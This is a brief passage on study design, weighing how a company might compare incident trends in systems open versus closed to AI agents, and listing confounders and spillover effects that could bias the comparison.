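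A company could use its existing records to compare incident trends in systems open to AI agents with those in systems closed to them. This would help account for several other explanations at once, including new severity rules, better detection and company-wide layoffs. But the closed systems are likely to have stricter tests and more experienced staff, so they may react differently to the same pressures. They also share networks and reviewers with the rest of the company, so agents' changes could raise incidents there too, causing the comparison to understate the harm from agents.
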